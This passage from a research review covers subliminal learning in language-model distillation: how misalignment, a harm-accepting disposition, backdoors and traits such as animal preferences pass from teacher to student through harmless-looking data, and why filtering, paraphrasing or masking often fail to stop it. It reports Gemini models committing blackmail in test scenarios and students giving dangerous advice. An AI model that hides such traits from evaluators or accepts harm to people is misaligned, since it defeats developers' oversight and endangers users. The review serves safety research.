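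The theorem does not determine how much of a trait will pass. If the trait has no effect on the outputs the student trains on, $J\Delta$ is zero and nothing passes. Zhang and Chen trained image classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match only the classifiers' outputs for handwritten digits. Almost none of the confusion passed between convolutional networks, but students that were small fully connected networks confused trousers with sandals about 41% as often as their teachers.

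The theorem also covers only the first step. After that, the student's weights have changed, and later steps could move them in a different direction. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows whole training runs of a digit classifier with three extra, meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Averaged over 100 runs, the student classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

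On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, so they were almost perpendicular. But when Kitkana and Arora removed that small component whenever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10.1%, and the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. A milder remedy, which kept the student's outputs close to their original values early in training, left accuracy at 49.0%.

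### Does the theorem cover text the student writes?

Cloud and colleagues' main experiments used text the teacher had written, but their theorem allows any inputs. Since a prefix is an input to a language model, it is reasonable to infer that the argument also covers prefixes written by the student, at least while the student is near the initialization it shares with the teacher.

The inference holds even for the common form of on-policy distillation that scores only the token the student sampled. Let $g$ be the gradient of that token's log-probability. Near the start, the token's reward is about $g\cdot\Delta$. The update is the reward times $g$, so its component towards the teacher is proportional to $(g\cdot\Delta)^2$, which again cannot be negative. In cloning, the update is $g$ for the token the teacher wrote, so its component towards the teacher is proportional to $g\cdot\Delta$, which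 can have either sign.

Suppose the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and $g\cdot\Delta$ is $+0.1$ for one and $-0.1$ for the other. The teacher's probabilities are then about 0.55 and 0.45. Cloning moves the student by $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ each time, for an average of $+0.01$. On-policy distillation moves it by about $+0.01$ whichever token it samples. By this reasoning, on-policy distillation should pass on a trait with less noise than cloning, provided the teacher and student are still close.

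*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested on-policy transfer in small base models. The teachers learned from synthetic documents about how much people love a certain animal, such as bears. Each student then wrote continuations of ordinary documents, a filter removed text that mentioned the animal, and the student was trained toward the teacher's probabilities on what remained. The students picked up the preference. In a related test, on-policy distillation took fewer training steps than cloning on number lists.

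Some of this transfer was easier to explain than the owl result. A teacher that favours bears gives "bear" a higher probability at many positions, and the student trains on those probabilities even if the word never appears in the text, so a filter that checks only the text would miss them. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most probable tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer, but some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

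Tang and colleagues also found that traits can transfer without shared initialisation. With cloning, 97% of same-model students showed a stronger preference than every control student, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. With on-policy distillation, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Traits can also pass between model families, as the next section discusses.

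### A direction in the model's activations

The theorem does not explain how a list of numbers can carry a liking for cats in particular. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of values that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They measured two such vectors:

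$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{trait prompt})-h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt})-h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt})\big]$$

Here $h$ is the activations, averaged over many requests to continue a list of numbers. The first vector is the effect of telling the model to love cats, and the second is the effect of training on the teacher's numbers. Their cosine similarity rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on ordinary numbers.

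When Blank and colleagues removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from a teacher's activations but left its prompt in place, students trained on the teacher's numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When the researchers added the vector to a model with no such prompt, students trained on that model's numbers did acquire the trait. In trained students, undoing the change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

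On this account, the vector for cats also has arbitrary side effects on which numbers the model writes. A student can predict the teacher's numbers better by acquiring the vector, which also makes it like cats. Because the side effects differ between models, a student built from a different model would predict the numbers little better by acquiring its own cat vector. The account also predicts which traits students will learn. Among 16 animals, students generally learned a preference best when its vector had a large effect on the original model's answers. Four animals' vectors had no effect on those answers, and students learned none of those four preferences.

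Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced a similar effect without a teacher. They trained models on uniformly random numbers, but excluded from the loss any numbers they predicted would push the model away from a chosen animal. This changed the animal the models named as their favourite. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds.

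A student may also learn a trait somewhat different from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students sometimes picked up a stronger preference for a related colour than for the teacher's own. Testing a student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss part of what it learned.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on's rank limits how complex it can be. The researchers trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt in training and testing. The students mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. With full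 fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, the effect disappeared.

The system prompt mattered even more. The table shows how often students mentioned wolves at rank 8, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
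| ChatGPT ("You are ChatGPT…") | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

Two findings count against the claim about LoRA. Lawrence Feng's post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) reports transfer at every rank and under full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, using plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought could not produce it.

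The dependence on the system prompt is a bigger problem for safety testing. The student in the last row almost never mentions wolves under Qwen's system prompt but almost always does under another, so a developer who tested it only with Qwen's would have no reason to suspect anything.

### The same misaligned teachers under three methods

Favourite animals are convenient to measure, but a developer would worry more about a student that gives dangerous advice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much of this kind of misalignment a student picks up from its teacher through cloning, offline distillation and on-policy distillation.

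Each teacher was an aligned model fine-tuned on 4,100 prompts with harmful responses of one kind, such as bad medical advice. Training this narrow can make a model misaligned on other subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. The twelve kinds of harmful response covered three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Every student started from the same aligned model as its teacher.

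The students learned from 240 harmless prompts on a wide range of subjects, and Askin and colleagues matched the methods as follows:

1. The teacher wrote five responses to each prompt. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored them from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and only responses scoring above 60 on both stayed in the dataset.
2. Cloning and offline distillation trained on these same responses.
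3. For on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own responses to the same prompts, as many per prompt as had passed the filter.
4. All three methods used the same batch size and made three passes through the data.

In the tests, a response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B with four of the teachers, all at the same learning rate. The original model gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The mathematics columns come from a separate experiment in which the students trained on 7,500 mathematics problems instead of the ordinary prompts.

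| Method | Misaligned after ordinary prompts | Share of the gap to the teacher | Misaligned after mathematics | Share of the gap to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 57.6% | 66% | 25.6% | 25% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 79% | 24.5% | 23% |
| Offline distillation | 71.5% | 85% | 31.8% | 33% |

On-policy distillation passed on more of the teacher's misalignment than cloning did, even though the student trained on its own text rather than the teacher's.

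The ranking of the two distillation methods is less certain. Askin and colleagues also tested all twelve teachers on all twelve kinds of prompt, choosing the best of six learning rates for each method.

| Model | Teacher | Cloning | On-policy | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

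Here the two distillation methods are within about a point of each other, and cloning is 10 to 13 points behind. Cloning and offline distillation used the same text, so the difference between them must come from the extra information in the teacher's full probabilities. On-policy distillation took longer to have its full effect. In a set of Llama runs, it was 5 points behind offline distillation after one pass through the data but only about 1 point behind after three.

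In another test, Askin and colleagues kept offline distillation with the usual forward KL and changed only the text, replacing the teacher's responses with stored ones from the original aligned model. The student became about as misaligned as when it trained on the teacher's own text. DAgger also pairs student-written text with forward KL, so this result is some evidence that DAgger would pass on misalignment too.

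These results seem to conflict with the Spanish-reasoning experiment by Piskorz and colleagues, in which training on student text with reverse KL mostly prevented the transfer. The results probably differ because the student in that experiment almost never wrote Spanish. Bad advice, by contrast, uses much the same words as good advice, and the original Llama model already gave misaligned responses occasionally. On-policy distillation may therefore block unfamiliar habits better than bad versions of familiar ones.

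*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of trait, a hidden conditional behaviour, and found that it passed to the student more strongly on-policy than offline, even with the same loss.

### Why filtering the student's rollouts did not help

One explanation for the on-policy result is that the student occasionally writes something harmful, the teacher rewards it, and the behaviour becomes more common. If so, removing the harmful rollouts should prevent the transfer. Askin and colleagues had Gemini check each rollout against the same cut-off of 60 before the student trained on it. The filter kept 80–85% of rollouts.

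| Model | On-policy, unfiltered | On-policy, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.8% |

The filter made almost no difference. It checks the student's text, but the student learns from the teacher's scores for that text, and the scores can be harmful even when the text is harmless. Suppose the student writes "If the rash spreads, see a doctor" and gives the word "see" a probability of 0.60, while the misaligned teacher gives it 0.20. The response is good advice, so it passes the filter. But the reward for "see" is $\ln(0.20/0.60)\approx-1.10$, so training makes the student less likely to recommend seeing a doctor.

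Gan and colleagues designed an outcome filter for mathematics. A safety version of it might do better, because it would drop good responses that the teacher rates lower than the student does. Some harmful guidance could still get through in the responses it kept.

### The teacher sets the direction and the data the amount

In distillation, unlike cloning, one model can write the text while another supplies the target, so an experiment can show which of the two matters. Askin and colleagues ran such an experiment using offline distillation with two Qwen3-14B models, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries.

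| Teacher misaligned on | Text from a model misaligned on | Misaligned medical advice | Average over four kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 74.8% | 52.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 76.0% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 22.2% | 16.4% |

Changing the source of the text moved the average by less than 4 points, while changing the teacher moved it by at least 35. Even with text from another model family, Llama, students of misaligned Qwen teachers reached 58.9%, compared with 62.4% for text from Qwen models.

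The task on which the teacher was misaligned mattered more than the subject. For OLMo students trained on-policy, average misalignment ranged from 18.4% with summarisation teachers to 54.5% with tutoring teachers, but only from 35.3% to 38.0% across the three subjects. Part of the difference between tasks arises because the summarisation teachers were themselves much less misaligned.

Much less misalignment passed to the students with mathematics prompts than with ordinary prompts, even though the mathematics experiment used 6.25 times as many responses and about twice as many updates. Askin and colleagues suggest that mathematics offers fewer divergence tokens, which are positions where a misaligned teacher's next token would differ from an aligned one's. A later method masks these tokens. Restricting a suspect teacher to mathematics would therefore reduce the damage, but the students trained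 on mathematics still gave misaligned responses more than three times as often as the original model.

The transfer may not be entirely subliminal. A response needed only 60 out of 100 for alignment to pass the filter, so some mildly bad advice probably remained in the teacher-written text. The best evidence that this advice doesn't explain the transfer comes from a test with 2,000 mathematics problems. Offline distillation on the reference solutions, which no misaligned model had written, still produced a misalignment rate of 21.8%, compared with 28.0% on the teacher's own solutions. Training on mathematics probably didn't cause the rise by itself, because if the teacher had been the original aligned model, its probabilities would have matched the student's exactly and the loss would have been zero from the start.

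### Aligned teachers reversed the damage

If the teacher sets the direction, an aligned teacher should repair a misaligned student. Askin and colleagues started with misaligned students and used the original aligned model as the teacher. All three methods returned misalignment close to its original level. They also tried offline distillation on 800 of the harmful responses that had misaligned each student.

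| Student | Before | After distillation on ordinary prompts | After distillation on harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Cloning those harmful responses had made the students misaligned, and distilling an aligned teacher's probabilities on the same text reversed the misalignment. The tests measured how students answer new prompts, so they do not show whether an aligned teacher can get a student to stop partway through a harmful response.

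Misaligned students became about as aligned as the aligned teachers they learned from, but aligned students did not become as misaligned as their misaligned teachers. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain this. Filtering explains little of the difference, because on-policy students of misaligned teachers were less misaligned than their teachers even without a filter. Misalignment may also be easy to repair in this setting, since ordinary fine-tuning on aligned responses from almost any one subject and task brought it close to zero too.

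Each student's aligned teacher here was the student itself before it was misaligned. A developer who still has that earlier model could go back to it, so this kind of repair is useful mainly when the student has since learned something worth keeping.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

Askin and colleagues knew what kind of misalignment to test for, but a developer may not know what a teacher has passed on. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, describe a way to look for an unknown trait. The teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and a separate copy of the original model trains on each. The skills learned should vary from one task to another, while a trait of the teacher's should appear in every copy to about the same degree. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary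 across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}.$$

Suppose four copies change by 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 in the direction of a trait, and by 9, 1, 9 and 1 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so it points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 16. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.3 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

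The developer can then amplify this direction in the model and see how its answers change. In tests with animal preferences, amplifying the direction made models mention the preferred animal in response to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, and it relies on the trait passing about equally through every dataset. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that passes unevenly is less of a concern because students would not inherit it reliably. But the misalignment that Askin and colleagues studied passed very unevenly. Under offline distillation, students closed 85% of the gap to the teacher with ordinary prompts and 33% with mathematics. Such a trait could be harder for this method to find and still be dangerous.

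## Teachers that accept or avoid harm, with students from other model families

The misaligned teachers in the previous section gave openly harmful advice, and their students usually started from the same weights. A developer is more likely to distil from an outside model that answers questions correctly and refuses harmful requests, but has poor judgement in situations nobody tested. Tang and Yen (2026) created this kind of flaw on purpose in *Imprinting*, with teachers that differed in how readily they would put people at risk to meet a business goal. Students from several model families learned only from the teachers' correct answers to ordinary science and reasoning questions.

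### Teachers that differ in one disposition

Tang and Yen used 22 unfinished sentences, each with a harm-avoiding and a harm-accepting ending. In one, the model either holds back a change that carries a 2% chance of injury or treats the risk as low enough to go ahead. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to produce the harm-avoiding endings and another to produce the harm-accepting ones. During training, an optimiser pushed each copy's internal activations towards the other ending, so the copy had to learn a preference strong enough to withstand the push.

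A third copy served as a control and learned neutral choices in the same format, such as metres over feet. In an earlier pilot, models had learned to agree or disagree with short statements, and statements unrelated to safety or personality produced 59% to 68% of the change in harm acceptance, so a control was necessary.

The main test was ManagerBench, which asks a model to run an operation such as a delivery fleet. In one scenario, faster routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of such scenarios in which the model picks the safe option. Other scenarios put only property at risk, and control pragmatism is the share of these in which the model accepts the loss and meets its goal. A model that rejected every risky option would score 100% on harm avoidance and 0% on control pragmatism.

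| Qwen3-32B teacher | Harm avoidance | Control pragmatism | Attack success rate (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.6% | 92.3% | 4.5% |
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 97.8% | 5.5% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 87.0% | 5.0% |
| Control | 48.6% | 91.9% | 5.5% |

The two trained teachers differ by 31.4 points in harm avoidance, mostly because the harm-accepting teacher moved 25.7 points from the original. Neither teacher differed significantly from the original in general knowledge or in how often it complied with harmful requests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have found nothing wrong with the harm-accepting teacher.

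### What students learned from correct answers

All four teachers answered 16,364 questions, and Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 that every teacher answered correctly at least once. For each question, they took the first correct answer from each of the original, harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. This gave three datasets with the same questions and no harmful requests or refusals. They used behaviour cloning to train a separate student on each dataset. The table shows the students' harm avoidance.

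| Student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.0% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 |

The gaps of 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite each come from a single training run. Two more runs per student, with different random seeds, gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The averages over the three runs are 23.2 and 19.6 points, or 74% and 62% of the gap between the teachers.

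Qwen2.5-7B is fairly close to the teacher, since the same company developed both and their tokenizers, which split text into tokens, are nearly the same. Granite, from IBM, is a better test of learning across model families. Its weights did not start from the same point as the teacher's, so Cloud and colleagues' theorem about shared initialisation cannot explain what it learned.

Testing a student before and after distillation could easily miss the effect of a harm-accepting teacher. Granite and Ministral avoided harm more often after learning from that teacher than they had before, and Qwen2.5-7B's decline was not statistically significant. The effect is clear only in comparison with a student of the original teacher, and most developers would have no such student.

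The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became more cautious when nobody could get hurt. Control pragmatism fell from 93.5% to 85.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 94.7% to 81.7% for Granite, so the students had partly learned a general reluctance to take risks.

With teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the effect was much weaker. These teachers were 26.8 points apart, nearly as far as the Qwen ones, but the gap between their students was 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral-8B and 0.3 for Granite. Ministral and the teachers come from the same company, so sharing a developer did not guarantee strong transfer. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports that hidden traits transfer much more weakly between different models than within one model.

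The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on refusals. Attack success rates on HarmBench were 20.5% for the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher, 22.0% for the student of the harm-avoiding teacher and 21.0% for the student of the original teacher, all above the untrained model's 12.5%. The teachers themselves refused at almost the same rate, so this result is not evidence that refusal habits fail to transfer. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that training on harmless data can weaken refusal when the teacher and student do share starting weights.

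### The same teachers scoring the student's own text

In the on-policy experiment, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite wrote their own answers to the same 6,943 questions, and one of the three teachers scored the answers. The table shows averages over three training runs for each student.

| Student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two |
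|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.4% | 35.8% | 7.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 33.4% | 42.5% | 9.1 |

The students acquired the teachers' disposition toward harm even though they trained on no text the teachers had written. The gap between students of the two teachers was significant in all six pairs of runs, though for Granite it ranged from about 4 to 15 points. Most of the gap came from the harm-accepting teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm-avoiding teacher had almost no more effect than the original teacher.

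Granite's tokenizer differs from the teacher's, so the program cuts each response into the shortest chunks that begin and end at a token boundary for both models, then compares the probabilities of whole chunks. Suppose Granite splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, while the teacher splits it into "uns" and "afe", with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The whole word has a probability of 0.20 under Granite and 0.10 under the teacher, so its reward is $\ln(0.10/0.20)\approx-0.69$. The teacher could score Qwen2.5-7B's tokens directly.

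The on-policy gaps were 7.4 and 9.1 points, while the offline averages were 23.2 and 19.6. The two experiments differed in much more than who wrote the text, so the smaller on-policy gaps may not mean that on-policy distillation passes on much less of a disposition.

| | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6,943 | The same 6,943 |
| Passes through the questions | 2 | About 2 |
| Text | Teacher's correct answers | Student's answers, right or wrong |
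| Loss | Cloning | Reverse KL, estimated from sampled tokens |
| Responses per update | 16 | 64 |
| Number of updates | About 870 | 217 |
| Learning rate | Rises to 0.0001, then falls | 0.00001 after a short warm-up |

The offline student made four times as many updates, at a peak learning rate ten times as high. Both experiments used the AdamW optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, whatever the size of the gradient. The offline student's weights could therefore move about twenty times as far in total, allowing for the falling learning rate.

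Offline training on the original teacher raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance by 10.3 points, while on-policy training raised it by only 0.6, so the on-policy student may have learned less overall. This explanation fits Granite less well. Granite's harm avoidance rose by 20.6 points offline and 15.5 on-policy, yet its on-policy gap was less than half its offline gap.

Tang and Yen chose the on-policy settings in advance and did not tune them. The trained students wrote longer answers, and 7% to 13% of their answers to the held-out knowledge questions had no readable conclusion. An earlier on-policy run failed because the student's responses shrank from 449 tokens to 6 within 125 updates. That run credited each token with the rewards of all later tokens, and since those rewards are negative on average, the student could improve its total by stopping sooner.

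So the figures are good evidence that both methods can pass a disposition to another model family, but they don't reliably show which method passes on more. Askin and colleagues did match the learning rate, and found that on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than cloning. However, their teachers and students shared starting weights, so the ranking might not hold across families.

### Masking the tokens where the teachers differ

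Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens to find what carried the disposition in the offline data. They counted a position if the token there was the most probable one under the teacher that generated the text but not under the other teacher. About 2% of positions qualified.

None of the forty most common divergence tokens from either teacher is related to harm or safety. Most are words like "the" and "with", punctuation or formatting. Context also matters, since "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

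Some of the less common words look like leftovers from the teachers' own training. The harm-accepting teacher used "spread", "round" and "highlights" unusually often, and the endings it had learned include treating spread harm as lighter, rounding a risk down and highlighting a rival tool's risks. The harm-avoiding teacher did the same with "hold", "alone" and "outcome", which also appear in its endings. A model that acquired its disposition in some other way might therefore overuse different words.

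Tang and Yen then trained new students on the same answers but left the divergence tokens out of the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of random tokens on which the teachers agreed.

| Student | Tokens left out | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 31.0% | 58.1% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 31.7% | 51.3% | 19.6 |
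| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 28.0% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 27.5% | 53.6% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence | 36.8% | 46.3% | 9.5 |

For Granite, masking removed 59% of the gap without a significant loss of accuracy on held-out questions. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less convincing. Its masked gap of 19.6 points lies within the range of 18.7 to 27.7 seen when only the random seed changed. Nearly all the reduction also came from the harm-avoiding teacher's student becoming less careful, while the harm-accepting teacher's student, the one a developer would want to repair, stayed at about 31%.

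Masking probably falls short because it catches only positions where the teachers' first choices differ. If one teacher gives a word a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the word is the first choice of both but will still appear more often in the first teacher's answers. The method also needs a second teacher for comparison. A developer who has the suspect model's original version could try using that instead, but someone distilling from another company's finished model usually couldn't.

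These teachers were hard to tell apart, but Dang and colleagues found much cruder differences in their filtered agent plans. Their deletion-prone teacher wrote 9 to 14 words per plan, compared with about 65 for the original model, and a simple classifier based only on which words appeared always distinguished the two.

### Rewriting or replacing the answers

If the disposition depends on a teacher's choice of words, having another model paraphrase the answers might remove it. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the answers, and kept only questions for which all three rewritten answers were still correct. In every combination of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm significantly more than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite students, the gap was 22.2 points with Qwen2.5-7B as the rewriter, 14.7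 with Ministral and 7.3 with Granite.

The paraphrases were not very thorough. When Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, more than 90% of the words at divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the new answer, and 63% to 66% were divergence tokens there too. A rewriter that changed more might remove more of the disposition, but it could also make some answers incorrect.

Rewriting also had its own effects. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points when Ministral rewrote the original teacher's answers, and rose by 18.6 points when Granite rewrote them. A developer who uses a rewriter to clean up a teacher's data is in effect adding a second teacher, and would need to test the rewriter too.

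Tang and Yen found that replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's answers to the same questions worked better.

| Share of answers from the original teacher | Qwen2.5-7B, harm avoidance | Granite-4.1-8B, harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| 25% | 39.3% | 35.3% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| 75% | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 44.7% |

Replacing half the answers was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B statistically indistinguishable from a student of the original teacher; for Granite, it took replacing three-quarters. But a developer with a better teacher that can answer the same questions might as well use it for all of them, unless the suspect teacher is much more capable.

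### Safety training after distillation

Tang and Yen also tried three ways to repair students that had already learned from the harm-accepting teacher, and applied the same methods to students of the original teacher for comparison. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 safety responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. The other two used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. Generic DPO used 5,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and targeted DPO used 5,000 pairs written in the style of ManagerBench. The table gives harm avoidance.

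| Student | Teacher | No safety training | Safety SFT | Generic DPO | Targeted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 3.1% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 3.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 7.6% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.0% | 4.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

Safety fine-tuning nearly eliminated harm avoidance, raised attack success rates on HarmBench to at least 60% for all four students, and cut their accuracy on held-out knowledge questions by 13 to 27 points. The prompts were not the cause, since generic DPO used the same ones and led to improvements. Fine-tuning did worse possibly because it trains a student to copy everything about a response, including any harm left in the safer of two flawed answers, while DPO trains it on the difference between them. Fine-tuning also used a peak learning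 rate twenty times that of DPO, which may account for some of the general damage.

Generic DPO made the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student more harm-avoiding than any of the teachers, although the student's control pragmatism fell from 92.7% to 75.4%. It was less effective on Qwen2.5-7B, where the harm-accepting teacher's student reached only 39.3% harm avoidance, lower than the original teacher's student with no safety training. Yet the success rate of attacks on it fell from 20.5% to 4.0%, so a developer who tracked refusals would have thought the repair had worked.

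PropensityBench, a test of tool use under pressure, revealed another weakness in the repair. Generic DPO had mostly taught the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student to avoid tools that sound dangerous. The test offers an agent a harmful shortcut when the proper tool keeps failing, and varies whether the shortcut's name sounds harmful while keeping the consequences in its description the same. Among scenarios in which the student called any tool, it used the shortcut 75% of the time under the harmful name and 86% under the harmless one before DPO. After DPO, the rates were 26% and 70%.

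Before any repair, students of the harm-accepting teacher also used the harmfully named shortcut more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher. This difference is hard to interpret because for Qwen2.5-7B it came mainly from how often the students called any tool at all, and for Granite it mostly disappears if unfinished scenarios count as failures.

### Traits that nobody planted

Tang and Yen trained their teachers hard towards a single disposition, which may have made that disposition unusually easy to pass on. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an Alignment Forum post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied three unintended traits in Gemini models. The models sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, blackmailed someone in a contrived test scenario, or expressed distress when a user kept telling them they were wrong.

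The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model. Every run used the same prompts, but the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of two Chinese models (Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1), or Olmo's original data. Students of the three named teachers roughly followed their teacher's scores for date confusion and blackmail, though they doubted the date less often than their teachers and committed blackmail more often. The students' level of distress hardly depended on the teacher.

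By this rough measure, blackmail transferred more strongly than the planted disposition, where the gap between students was smaller than the gap between teachers. But a student's blackmail rate can also reflect its own earlier training, and there were no matched pairs of teachers to separate that from the teacher's influence. Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights. For blackmail, it suggests that the student learns Gemini's readiness to play roles, and that blackmail is part of the role in the test.

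The evidence for this comes from the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts and Olmo's data for the rest was enough to produce blackmail, and using Olmo's data for those prompts and Gemini's answers for the rest prevented it. Yet deleting the 540 prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. Date confusion followed the same pattern with the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. As with the harm-accepting teacher, removing suspect material did not work, but replacing it with better answers did.

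The company CTGT found no transfer of political censorship when it distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, into OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS for financial reasoning. It tested for censorship with 152 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Great Leap Forward and one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. According to *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by the company's founder, cgorlla, the teacher treated the two prompts in the core political pairs 45 points differently on a 100-point scale, while every student stayed within 1 point of its base model.

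Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the study covers only one pair of models. The training sets were also small, with fewer than 200 examples each, compared with 6,943 for Tang and Yen. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) argues that hidden traits become easier to detect in students as the dataset grows, and that transfer between model families is noisier.

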